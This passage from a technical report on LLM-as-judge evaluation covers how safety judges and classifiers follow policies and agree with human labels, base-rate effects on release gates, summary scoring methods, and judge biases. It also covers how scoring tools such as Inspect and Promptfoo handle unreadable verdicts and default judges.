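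For the classifier, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results from September 2024 on the same public 2022 dataset, but uses a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarizes precision across all possible cut-offs, and a perfect result is 1. It ranges from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. It tends to be lower for categories with few examples, so it isn't clear how much worse the classifier is at detecting threats than sexual content.

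F1 uses a single cut-off, so the two sets of figures don't show whether the classifier or the policy-reading judge is more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier is therefore a sensible choice when its categories closely match the developer's policy. The case for a policy-reading judge depends on whether it can follow a policy that differs from the usual one. The two public datasets don't test this well because OpenAI used its own policies, or a prompt adapted from them.

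### Whether the judge follows the policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a policy covering five kinds of harm. Much of the testing used 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese that professional annotators had labeled. Accuracy was about the same without the policy, so the judges may have been applying a standard learned in training rather than the policy.

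The researchers then changed the policy. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even a neutral mention of any of the five subjects unsafe, so a question about where to find self-harm resources became a violation. The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but on average the judges changed only about 5%.

The judges mostly understood the instructions. When the policy banned only ball sports, most of them classified everything correctly. Claude models were among the exceptions, misclassifying 15% to 45% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but allowed under that policy. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, the judges adapted to the changed policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly.

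Developers can also try neutral labels. They should test the judge on a few dozen outputs where their policy and a typical one give different answers, because judges that agreed more with human labels weren't consistently better at following a changed policy. Judges were more likely to use new facts than new rules. On English prompts containing recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised average F1 by 0.06.

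The wording of a judge prompt can change the result even when the policy stays the same. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts that shared one definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Prompts with the same structure but different phrasing produced gaps of up to 20 points.

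Most of this variation probably came from the copyright requests, a quarter of the total. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. It's often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the shared definition, which covered information that enables harmful behavior, doesn't fit that question well. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows inconsistency but not which prompt was best. A classifier has no prompt to reword, so it avoids this inconsistency, although OpenAI's upgrades can still change its scores.

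### Tests against human labels

An output's style can affect the verdict even when its content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of which a majority of three annotators had labeled harmful, and had another language model rewrite them as bullet points, formal news or stories. People who labeled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares how four open judges from 2024 scored the harmfulness of the originals and the stories.

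| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

Three of the judges were more lenient when responses were written as stories, missing more harmful responses and wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. With HarmBench's judge, the reported harmful rate would fall from 55% to 39%, though people saw no change in safety. Bullet points made little difference. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses, so a change of a few points could be due to chance, but HarmBench's judge missed 12 more harmful responses in story form. A team that changes its product's writing style should recheck the judge before concluding that the new version is safer.

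Newer judges can agree well with people. *RedVox* tested its judge, GPT-5.5 with a written rubric and examples in each language, on 250 human-labeled items. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.79 with two possible labels and 0.72 with three, about the same as that among the human annotators (0.78 and 0.65). In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge's labels. Because they were shown those labels, they may have been more likely to agree than if they had labeled the responses themselves.

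Overall figures like these can hide large differences between languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on responses to 50 harmful prompts per language:

| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Part of the gap may come from the human labels. GPT-5 translated all the responses into Korean before the annotators read them, so a bad translation from Swahili could make a correct verdict look wrong. The samples are also small, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

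Judges can also struggle with different ways of writing the same language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested moderation models on implicit hate, which uses no openly hateful words, in 11 languages. The smallest of three safety judges scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one between 54% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on Arabic and on Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. All three were built to judge chatbot requests rather than hate speech, so this is a hard test, but a team that moderates a forum with one of them would be using it for the same task.

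A judge trained for safety can be more accurate than a general model that knows the language well. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, the safety judge Qwen3Guard matched human labels on 84.7% of responses, well ahead of three general Arabic models. The Arabic models' accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the responses, so using them as judges could distort a comparison between products.

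Agents seem to be harder to judge than chatbots. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23% to 41%. A companion exercise on chatbots, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found an LLM judge promising as a baseline but concluded that subtle harms still need human review. Its reported safety rates use the human verdict wherever the judge and human reviewers disagree.

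### When violations are rare

In most of these tests, harmful content was common. In an ordinary product it may be very rare, and then even an accurate scorer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of outputs are violations, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. For 10,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 297 | 387 |
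| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The scorer flags 3.87% of the outputs, nearly four times the true violation rate. Only 90 of the 387 flags, about 23%, are correct. The scorer wrongly flags just 3% of clean outputs, but there are 99 times as many clean outputs as violations.

On a test set in which half the outputs are violations, about 97% of the same scorer's flags would be correct. A developer who sees that figure in a benchmark report should expect a lower one in production, where violations are much rarer.

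The false alarms also make changes in quality hard to detect. If the team halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only from 3.87% to about 3.44%. In a test of 1,000 outputs, that is a drop from about 39 flags to 34, and chance alone often moves the count by six. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the flagged share rises only to 4.74%. A developer with good estimates of sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate with a formula covered in a later section.

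This scorer would flag about 3% of outputs even from a product with no violations, which makes it hard to set a limit for a release gate (a rule that blocks a new version if its score is too bad). If the gate allows at most 2% of outputs to be flagged, a violation-free product will usually fail a large test. If the gate allows no flags in a test of 200 outputs, that product has only a 0.2% chance of passing (0.97²⁰⁰). Raising the limit to 5% solves that problem, but then a version with twice as many violations as before will often pass.

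Improving specificity helps far more than improving sensitivity. If the scorer caught every violation but still wrongly flagged 3% of clean outputs, only 25% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90% of violations but wrongly flagged just 0.3% of clean outputs, about 75% of its flags would be right.

A second check on the flagged outputs can achieve this. Suppose a policy-reading judge with the same sensitivity and specificity reviews the 387 flags, and its errors are independent of the first scorer's. It would keep 81 of the 90 real violations and about 9 of the 297 false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the two would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a refusal that quotes an insult, so the improvement would be smaller. The second check also can't recover the 10 violations the first scorer missed. To find those, someone has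 to read a sample of the unflagged outputs.

A gate that blocks on serious violations should therefore use flags that a person has confirmed, and 387 outputs are few enough to read. Promptfoo also has a separate `guardrails` check, which reports whether the product's own safety filter flagged anything. The team needs to verify that the filter ran, because Promptfoo counts a response with no filter result as unflagged and gives it a score of 1.

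## Summarization: comparing summaries and checking them against the source

The `Summary` scorer in autoevals compares an output with another summary of the same text, usually one that an expert wrote. Braintrust describes it as a test of whether the output is the better summary. The judge reads the source text and both summaries, then picks one. In the template, the expert's summary is reportedly A and the output is B, and the judge's instructions are to ignore differences in style, grammar and punctuation and choose the summary that better describes the text. The reported score is 0 for A and 1 for B.

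### A win rate against one reference

The average of these scores is a win rate, which depends on the reference, as it did for the issue titles. If a model's summaries of 200 news articles beat a careful editor's summaries 80 times, the score is 0.40. The same summaries might beat a newspaper's one-line teasers for those articles 180 times and score 0.90.

A weak reference also makes the scorer less useful over time. Once a model wins 95% of the comparisons, no improvement can add more than five points. The developer can then replace the expert's summaries with summaries from the product's previous version, so that a score above 0.5 means the judge picks the new version more often.

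The scorer has no option for a tie. A model whose summaries were as good as the expert's would get about 0.5 from an unbiased judge, so a release gate set at 0.7 would block it. The library's `Translation` scorer sets a lower bar. It tests whether the output is as good as an expert's translation, so a model that matches the expert every time could score close to 1.

### One text, three summaries

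A verdict that one summary is better doesn't show what made it better. Summaries can differ in faithfulness (whether the source supports everything in them), coverage (how much of the important content they include), coherence (whether they read as a connected text) and concision. Take this invented notice:

> The library on Mill Street will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The work should take six weeks and cost the city $400,000. During the closure, readers can return books at the town hall, and the library will not charge late fees.

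It contains seven facts: the closure, its date, the reason, the duration, the cost, the place to return books and the waiver of late fees. Here are three summaries of it:

1. The Mill Street library will close.
2. There are no late fees. Books go to the town hall. The work costs $400,000 and takes six weeks. The closure begins on 3 March. The Mill Street library is closing for roof repairs.
3. The Mill Street library will close on 3 March for six weeks of roof repairs, and readers will have to keep their books until it reopens.

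| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No errors | 1 of 7 facts | Good | Best, 6 words |
| 2 | No errors | 7 of 7 facts | Worst, starts in the middle | Worst, 34 words |
| 3 | One false claim | 4 of 7 facts | Good | 26 words |

Summary 2 has the best coverage but is the least coherent and concise. Summary 3 probably makes the best first impression, but anyone who relies on it will keep books they could have returned. A judge's choice between two such summaries depends on how much weight it gives each quality, and the score doesn't show the developer those weights.

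Asking for one verdict on several qualities has the same drawback. In a template from Arize, the judge answers "good" or "bad" depending on whether the summary is "comprehensive, concise, coherent, and independent". A "bad" could refer to any of the four. The list also leaves out accuracy, so a judge following it exactly could pass a complete, well-written summary that contains a false claim. Arize's *Summarization* page now marks this evaluator as a legacy feature that a future version will remove.

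Other products report the qualities separately. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* describes a tool that gives conversation summaries one score for accuracy and another for completeness, with a written justification alongside the accuracy percentage. Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, returns an overall score along with scores for alignment (agreement with the source) and coverage. Its documentation describes an overall score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "partially accurate or incomplete". The two extra scores help a team tell which problem it has, since false claims and missing facts need different fixes.

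### G-Eval: rating one quality at a time

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, introduced the best-known method for rating a summary without comparing it to one written by an expert. The developer first describes the task and defines one quality on a scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5. A language model then expands this definition into evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a rating. The judge receives the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with space only for the rating. The process repeats for each quality.

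The final step deals with two habits that Liu and colleagues noticed in judges. They often give most summaries the same rating, such as 3 out of 5, and they stick to whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many summaries then tie. A language model assigns a probability to each rating it could write next, however, so G-Eval uses the whole distribution:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a possible rating and p(s) is the judge's probability of giving it. In this invented example, the most likely rating is 3 for both summaries:

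| | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2 |
| Summary Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.8 |

The weighting breaks the tie in favor of X. To convert each result to a number between 0 and 1, the developer subtracts 1 and divides by 4, which gives 0.55 and 0.45.

GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it rate each summary 20 times and used the frequency of each rating in place of its probability. This adds some noise. For summaries like X and Y, an average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true gap of 0.4 would rarely be reversed, but a gap of 0.1 would be reversed about 30% of the time. Current judges that reason before answering may need the same workaround, because their reasoning has probably determined the rating before they write the digit, and the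 probabilities at that point would show little of the earlier uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings for four qualities. SummEval's "consistency" is roughly what this report calls faithfulness. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
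|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with a reference) | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 |
| UniEval (a smaller model trained to evaluate text) | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| The same, without probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 |
| The same, without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 |

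The paper reports an average correlation of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, but the four correlations in its table average 0.536. Either way, the choice of judge mattered much more than the procedure. Removing the weighting or the generated steps lowers the average by less than 0.02, while replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowers it by about 0.13 and puts G-Eval behind the older UniEval.

These correlations were a clear advance in 2023, but they are moderate. For relevance, Kendall's tau, another correlation measure, was 0.433. Ignoring ties, that means GPT-4 put about 72% of pairs of summaries in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing. A score like this can distinguish two products over hundreds of summaries, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a single summary.

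*Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes another way to get finer scores. A language model writes summaries of the same article, ranging from very poor (1) to very good (5) on the chosen quality. The judge compares the summary under test with these, and the score is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to words such as "Better", "Similar" and "Worse". This gives the judge fixed points of comparison without requiring an expert's summary, but the result depends on the synthetic examples. If the summary that is supposed to be a 2 for faithfulness contains no real error, scores in the lower half of the scale mean little.

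### Counting supported claims

Faithfulness lends itself to a more detailed check because a judge can test each statement against the source. Autoevals includes a `Faithfulness` scorer for this property, separate from `Summary`. In the usual method, the judge splits the summary into individual claims and decides for each one whether the source supports it. Code then calculates:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

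Summary 3 of the library notice makes five claims: the library will close, the closure starts on 3 March, it lasts six weeks, the reason is roof repairs, and readers must keep their books. The notice supports the first four and contradicts the last, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

The score depends on how the judge splits the text into claims. If it treats everything before the comma as a single claim, summary 3 has two claims and scores 0.5. Padding the summary with five more supported claims, however trivial, would raise its score from 0.8 to 0.9 without removing the false statement. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so an error about where to return books lowers the score as much as an error about the library's street.

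A true claim can still count against the summary. If summary 3 added the mayor's correct name, the judge should mark the name as unsupported because the notice doesn't mention the mayor. The factuality template, by contrast, allows additions that don't contradict the reference answer.

The most serious gap is that a summary can say almost nothing and still get full marks. Summary 1 makes one claim, which the notice supports, so it scores 1.0. "This text is about a library" would also score 1.0. An empty summary has no claims, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the scoring code has to set a value for that case.

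A coverage score closes this gap by having the judge list the important facts in the source and check which of them appear in the summary.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Averaging the two scores would let summary 1 pass a cut-off of 0.5 even though it leaves out six of the seven facts. Taking the lower score prevents that. Neither score measures coherence, so the jumbled summary 2 gets full marks on both and needs a separate coherence rating.

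Small errors by the judge add up when a team requires every claim to pass. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of each other. A fully supported summary with ten claims then has an expected score of 0.95, but only about 60% of such summaries (0.95¹⁰) get a perfect score. A team that requires a score of 1.0 would therefore reject about 40% of them.

### How well judges find unsupported claims

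In 2023, Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval on QAGS, a set of news summaries that people had checked for statements the article doesn't support. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rank correlation with the human labels was 0.69 on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 0.54 on summaries from XSum, another news dataset. The XSum summaries reword the article more. Word overlap had almost no correlation with the human labels on XSum (−0.01). Rewording makes unsupported claims harder to detect, and current models reword heavily.

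Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark (2025) has models answer requests, including requests for summaries, using a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Several judge models from different companies first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfill the request, so a model can't score well with an evasive sentence. They then decide whether the document supports the whole response, and the benchmark combines their verdicts. The researchers chose the judges' prompts by testing candidates against human labels. Because each verdict covers the whole response, a long answer with one unsupported claim is judged the same as one with ten.

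FaithBench (2025), by Bao and colleagues, is a harder test of the judges. It contains summaries on which popular detection methods, including GPT-4o as a judge, had disagreed. The summaries came from ten models in eight model families, and human experts annotated them. Even the best detection methods were right only about 50% of the time.

That figure comes from summaries chosen because detectors disagreed on them, so it doesn't estimate how often a judge errs on ordinary summaries. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every item, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%. The selection therefore guarantees that at least some of the methods score near that level. None of them was reliably right in the disputed cases, so a team that runs two judges can send the summaries on which they disagree to a person. The judges in both benchmarks date from 2024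 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### The order of the two summaries

When comparing two summaries, some judges tend to favor whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Rating the summaries separately avoids this error. The test for it is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and count how often the judge picks a different summary. This happens in 100% of comparisons for a judge that always picks the first summary, and in 50% for one that chooses at random.

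Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed LLM judges pairs of news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order changed, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and a small version of Llama 2 reversed 89%. These figures combine two tasks, choosing the better summary and identifying the judge's own. Llama 2's rate is far above the 50% expected from random choice, so it was choosing mostly by position.

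The reversal rate alone doesn't show which position benefits or how far the score moves. For that, a developer needs all four combinations of verdicts. Here is an invented result for 200 texts:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Texts |
|---|---|
| The output both times | 90 |
| The expert's summary both times | 50 |
| Whichever came first | 48 |
| Whichever came second | 12 |

Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 60 of the judge's 200 verdicts (30%), and in most of those cases the judge chose whichever summary came first. The output won 138 comparisons when it came first and 102 when it came second, so the same summaries scored 0.69 or 0.51 depending on the order. The average over both orders is 0.60.

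If the last two rows had contained 30 texts each, the reversal rate would still be 30%, but the score would be 0.60 in both orders. The judge would be undecided on those texts without favoring a position. Running the judge twice in the same order helps distinguish the two problems, because any reversals between those runs must come from randomness.

If a template always lists the output in the same position, a judge's preference for one position biases every score in the same direction, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that bias. The title scorer in the autoevals documentation always lists the output first, and `Summary` reportedly lists it second. A judge that favors the first position would inflate scores from the title scorer and lower those from `Summary`.

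### The length of the summaries

Judges also tend to prefer longer outputs even when the extra text adds nothing, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, note in their review of earlier work. This matters particularly for summaries, whose purpose is to be short. A first check is to group the comparisons by relative length. These numbers are invented:

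| Output compared with the expert's summary | Texts | Output wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% longer | 130 | 91 | 70% |
| Within 20% | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| More than 20% shorter | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 119 | 60% |

The model appears to beat the expert overall but loses when the summaries are about the same length. This is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it, because the longer summaries may win by covering more of the source, which a reader could reasonably prefer.

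An experiment can separate the two explanations. The developer takes 50 summaries and adds to each a sentence that restates one of its points in different words. The judge then compares each padded summary with its original, in both orders. The padded version contains no new information, so a judge that consistently prefers it is making a mistake. If the judge picks the padded version in both orders for 20 of the 50 texts and the original for 5, length is affecting its verdicts.

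The simplest remedy is to give the model and the expert the same word limit. Developers who can't do that can report the win rate for summaries of similar length alongside the overall win rate.

Claim counting, by contrast, favors shorter summaries. Each additional claim is another chance to make an error, so a model can improve its faithfulness score by writing less. A team that uses both methods may see one score rise and the other fall after a change that affected only length.

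### A judge's preference for its own text

Liu and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, using summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average ratings than the writers' summaries, even for articles where people preferred the writer's version. However, people's agreement with one another about these summaries was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

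Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. They also collected 900 human judgments on pairs of model summaries. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 favored its own by a much wider margin.

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" tests whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from others 73.5% of the time, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, their preference for those summaries grew too. The researchers also labeled each summary with its source and sometimes switched the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary wrongly labeled as their own, though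 on CNN/DailyMail the labels made no clear difference. Developers should at least remove model names from anything the judge reads.

But a judge can choose its own summary for other reasons. Its summary may be better, and there is no objective way to rule that out, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers instead. The judge may also be unsure which text is better and choose its own about half the time even when it is worse, as it would with text from any other source.

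Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this uncertainty. They took cases in which GPT-5 had found the judge's own summary to be the worse of two. They then had the judge compare the better summary with one from a different model, which GPT-5 had also found worse. A judge that favors its own text should vote for its own losing summary more often than for the other model's. The middle column below is calculated from the published figures.

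| Judge and dataset | Vote for its own worse summary | Vote for another model's worse summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49% | 67% | −18 points |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 47% | 69% | −22 points |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47% | 70% | −23 points |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50% | 70% | −20 points |

Both judges favored the other model's losing summary over their own. This result undercuts the older evidence from summaries, but it relies on GPT-5's labels. The judges chose the summary GPT-5 had labeled worse about 70% of the time, so their standards evidently differed from GPT-5's. Two summaries that GPT-5 labeled as losing may also differ in quality. Human labels would make the test more convincing.

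Some self-preference remained on other tasks. Across all tasks (37,448 comparisons), about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half the individual results were still statistically significant. For example, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice test. Having the judge reason first reduced the preference for some models and increased it for others.

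A team can run the same control on its own data. For each text, it needs a summary by the judge's model, one by an unrelated model, and one by a third party that people preferred to both. If the judge prefers its own summary to the third party's on 45 of 100 texts, and the unrelated model's to the third party's on 30, the 15-point difference is an estimate of its self-preference.

Yang and colleagues instead tested whether judges favor their own answers when both answers in a pair are equally good. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its answers. More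 capable models weren't consistently less biased, and some very good judges strongly favored their own answers. Having the judge compare one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which is another reason to judge a summary's qualities separately.

The matching is approximate here too, because the two raters' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling a pair equal. On deliberately difficult cases, though, the method agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

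How much judges favor their own model family seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favored stories from their own family only slightly.

Comparing model output with human work can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for model-written text in general. With the `Summary` scorer, either preference raises the model's win rate when a person wrote the reference. Using a judge from another model family addresses only the preference for its own text.

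## What the scoring software decides: failed verdicts, default judges and repeatability

Two teams can give the same outputs to the same scorer and report different results, because scores also depend on library rules that don't appear in the template. These rules determine what happens when the judge's reply contains no usable verdict, which model judges if the developer names none, and what settings that model runs with. Inspect is a useful example because its documentation states most of these rules.

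### Wrong answers, errors and unreadable verdicts

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates failures of the tested model from failures of the tools that score it. An answer that is wrong, empty or in the wrong format counts as 0 and stays in the average. If the scoring code crashes, Inspect records an error and the item gets no score. If the code can't find a grade in the judge's reply, Inspect marks the item as unscored and leaves it out of the average.

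The policy illustrates this with a run of four items:

| Item | What happened | Value | Counts toward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Scoring error | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict | None | No |

Accuracy is 1/2, based on only half the items. By default Inspect would stop the whole run at item 3, so the example assumes that the developer has told it to continue. With another setting, `score_on_error`, Inspect scores whatever the model had produced before an error interrupted it. If that setting had been on, item 3 had failed while the model was still working, and the scorer had marked the partial work incorrect, accuracy would be 1/3.

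Inspect doesn't ask the judge again if it can't read the verdict. Its `retry_on_error` setting doesn't help, because Inspect treats scoring as complete once the judge has replied. The setting can also rerun the tested model, which may then give a different answer.

Missing verdicts can disappear from the totals when a developer runs each item several times. Suppose the judge marks an item correct in one of two runs and gives an unreadable reply in the other. Inspect's default average for the item is 1, and the summary lists one scored item and no unscored ones, so the missing verdict shows up only in the records of the individual runs.

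### How far missing verdicts can move a score

Suppose a judge marks 70 of 100 outputs correct and 20 incorrect, and its other 10 replies are unreadable. Inspect reports 70/90, or 77.8%, which assumes the judge would have accepted those 10 outputs at the same rate as the other 90. With all 100 verdicts, the score could be anywhere from 70%, if the judge rejected all 10, to 80%, if it accepted them all. The width of this range equals the share of missing verdicts, so a larger test doesn't narrow it if that share stays the same.

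Promptfoo would report 70% for the same replies. According to its *LLM Rubric* page, an error by the judge counts as a failure, even when the developer has reversed the check so that an output passes if it doesn't meet the criterion. Both rules are defensible, but a score that counts judge errors as failures reflects the judge's reliability as well as the product's quality.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested several rules for handling missing verdicts on real data. Of 52,500 judgments by seven models, 94.2% contained a readable verdict, but the smallest model gave none 23% of the time. Counting the missing verdicts as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a judge's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models. The effect is much smaller than 23 points because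 a default of "positive" is right for some answers and wrong for others. This offsetting doesn't happen in a product's score, because every missing verdict counted as a pass raises the score.

### When failures cluster

Missing verdicts distort comparisons between models the most, because judges rarely fail at random. In this invented example, two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A writes short answers, and the judge returns a readable verdict on every one. Model B writes very long answers to the 20 hardest questions, and the judge returns no usable verdict on any of them. B gets 5 of those 20 right and 65 of the other 80.

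| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 70% |
| Score if missing verdicts are left out | 70% | 81% |
| Score if missing verdicts count as failures | 70% | 65% |

One rule gives B an 11-point lead and the other puts it 5 points behind, though the models are equally accurate.

*JudgeSense* (2026) faces a similar problem because some of the judges it compares refuse to judge certain items. It recomputes each comparison on the items that every judge answered, and adds a harsher figure that counts each refusal as a disagreement. A team can do the same when comparing models. If A also got 65 of the 80 shared questions right, the two would tie at 81%, but the comparison would leave out the hardest questions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which one unreadable reply removes a prompt from every comparison involving that test condition.

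*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse questions about biological research. In a side test with three judges, one judge labeled 58.1% of answers "non-responsive", while the other two used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. The affected answers were long technical texts by Mistral Large 3, Amazon Nova Pro and DeepSeek R1. The study's usual rule counted "non-responsive" as a refusal, which would have inflated those models' refusal rates. After reading some of the answers, Weidener and colleagues excluded the label from the side test's count. A tally of unreadable verdicts wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the code could read all of these labels.

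Code can also misread a valid verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the code searched the judge's reply for "CORRECT" before searching for "INCORRECT". Since the second word contains the first, the code recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". The researchers noticed because the totals contradicted conversations they had read. They had stored the model's outputs, so they could rerun the judge in minutes without regenerating them. They advise looking for impossible counts, such as zero cases of an outcome known to occur, before trusting any labels.

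Many unreadable verdicts are preventable. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the replies hit a 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict. The judge was probably stuck repeating itself. Requiring a structured reply cut the failures to almost zero.

Some software takes the judge's first token as its verdict instead of reading the full reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that between 50.6% and 100% of first tokens were usable, depending on the setup, and that changing two characters in the answer format changed that share by 17 percentage points.

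### Which model judges by default

Inspect uses the judge named in the scorer or, failing that, the model that the developer has assigned to the "grader" role. If there is neither, the model under test judges its own answers. This is convenient for a quick trial, but it makes a comparison between two models unreliable because each has a different judge. A weak model that grades leniently can outscore a better model that grades strictly, even if neither favors its own text. UK AISI documents that setting `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` makes Inspect raise an error instead of falling back to the tested model.

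In Promptfoo, the default judge depends on which company's API key it finds. With an Anthropic key it uses Claude Sonnet 5, and with a Google key Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two colleagues who run the same configuration file with different keys can therefore get verdicts from different judges. With a Mistral key, the default is `mistral-large-latest`, a name that Mistral can point to a newer model at any time. For an OpenAI key, the `llm-rubric` page lists GPT-5, while Promptfoo's overview of its scorers lists GPT-6 Sol, so one page is probably out of date.

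Other products are less specific about the default judge. Databricks uses a model hosted on its own platform unless the developer picks another, and Braintrust's introductory example calls the factuality scorer without specifying a judge.

The choice of judge matters a lot for scores on a numeric scale. Ayyagari had four judges rate the same answers by ten models to MT-Bench questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average rating of 9.58 out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Rankings depended less on the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of that disagreement may come from how the judges treated answers cut off by a length limit.

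### Judges that change or disappear

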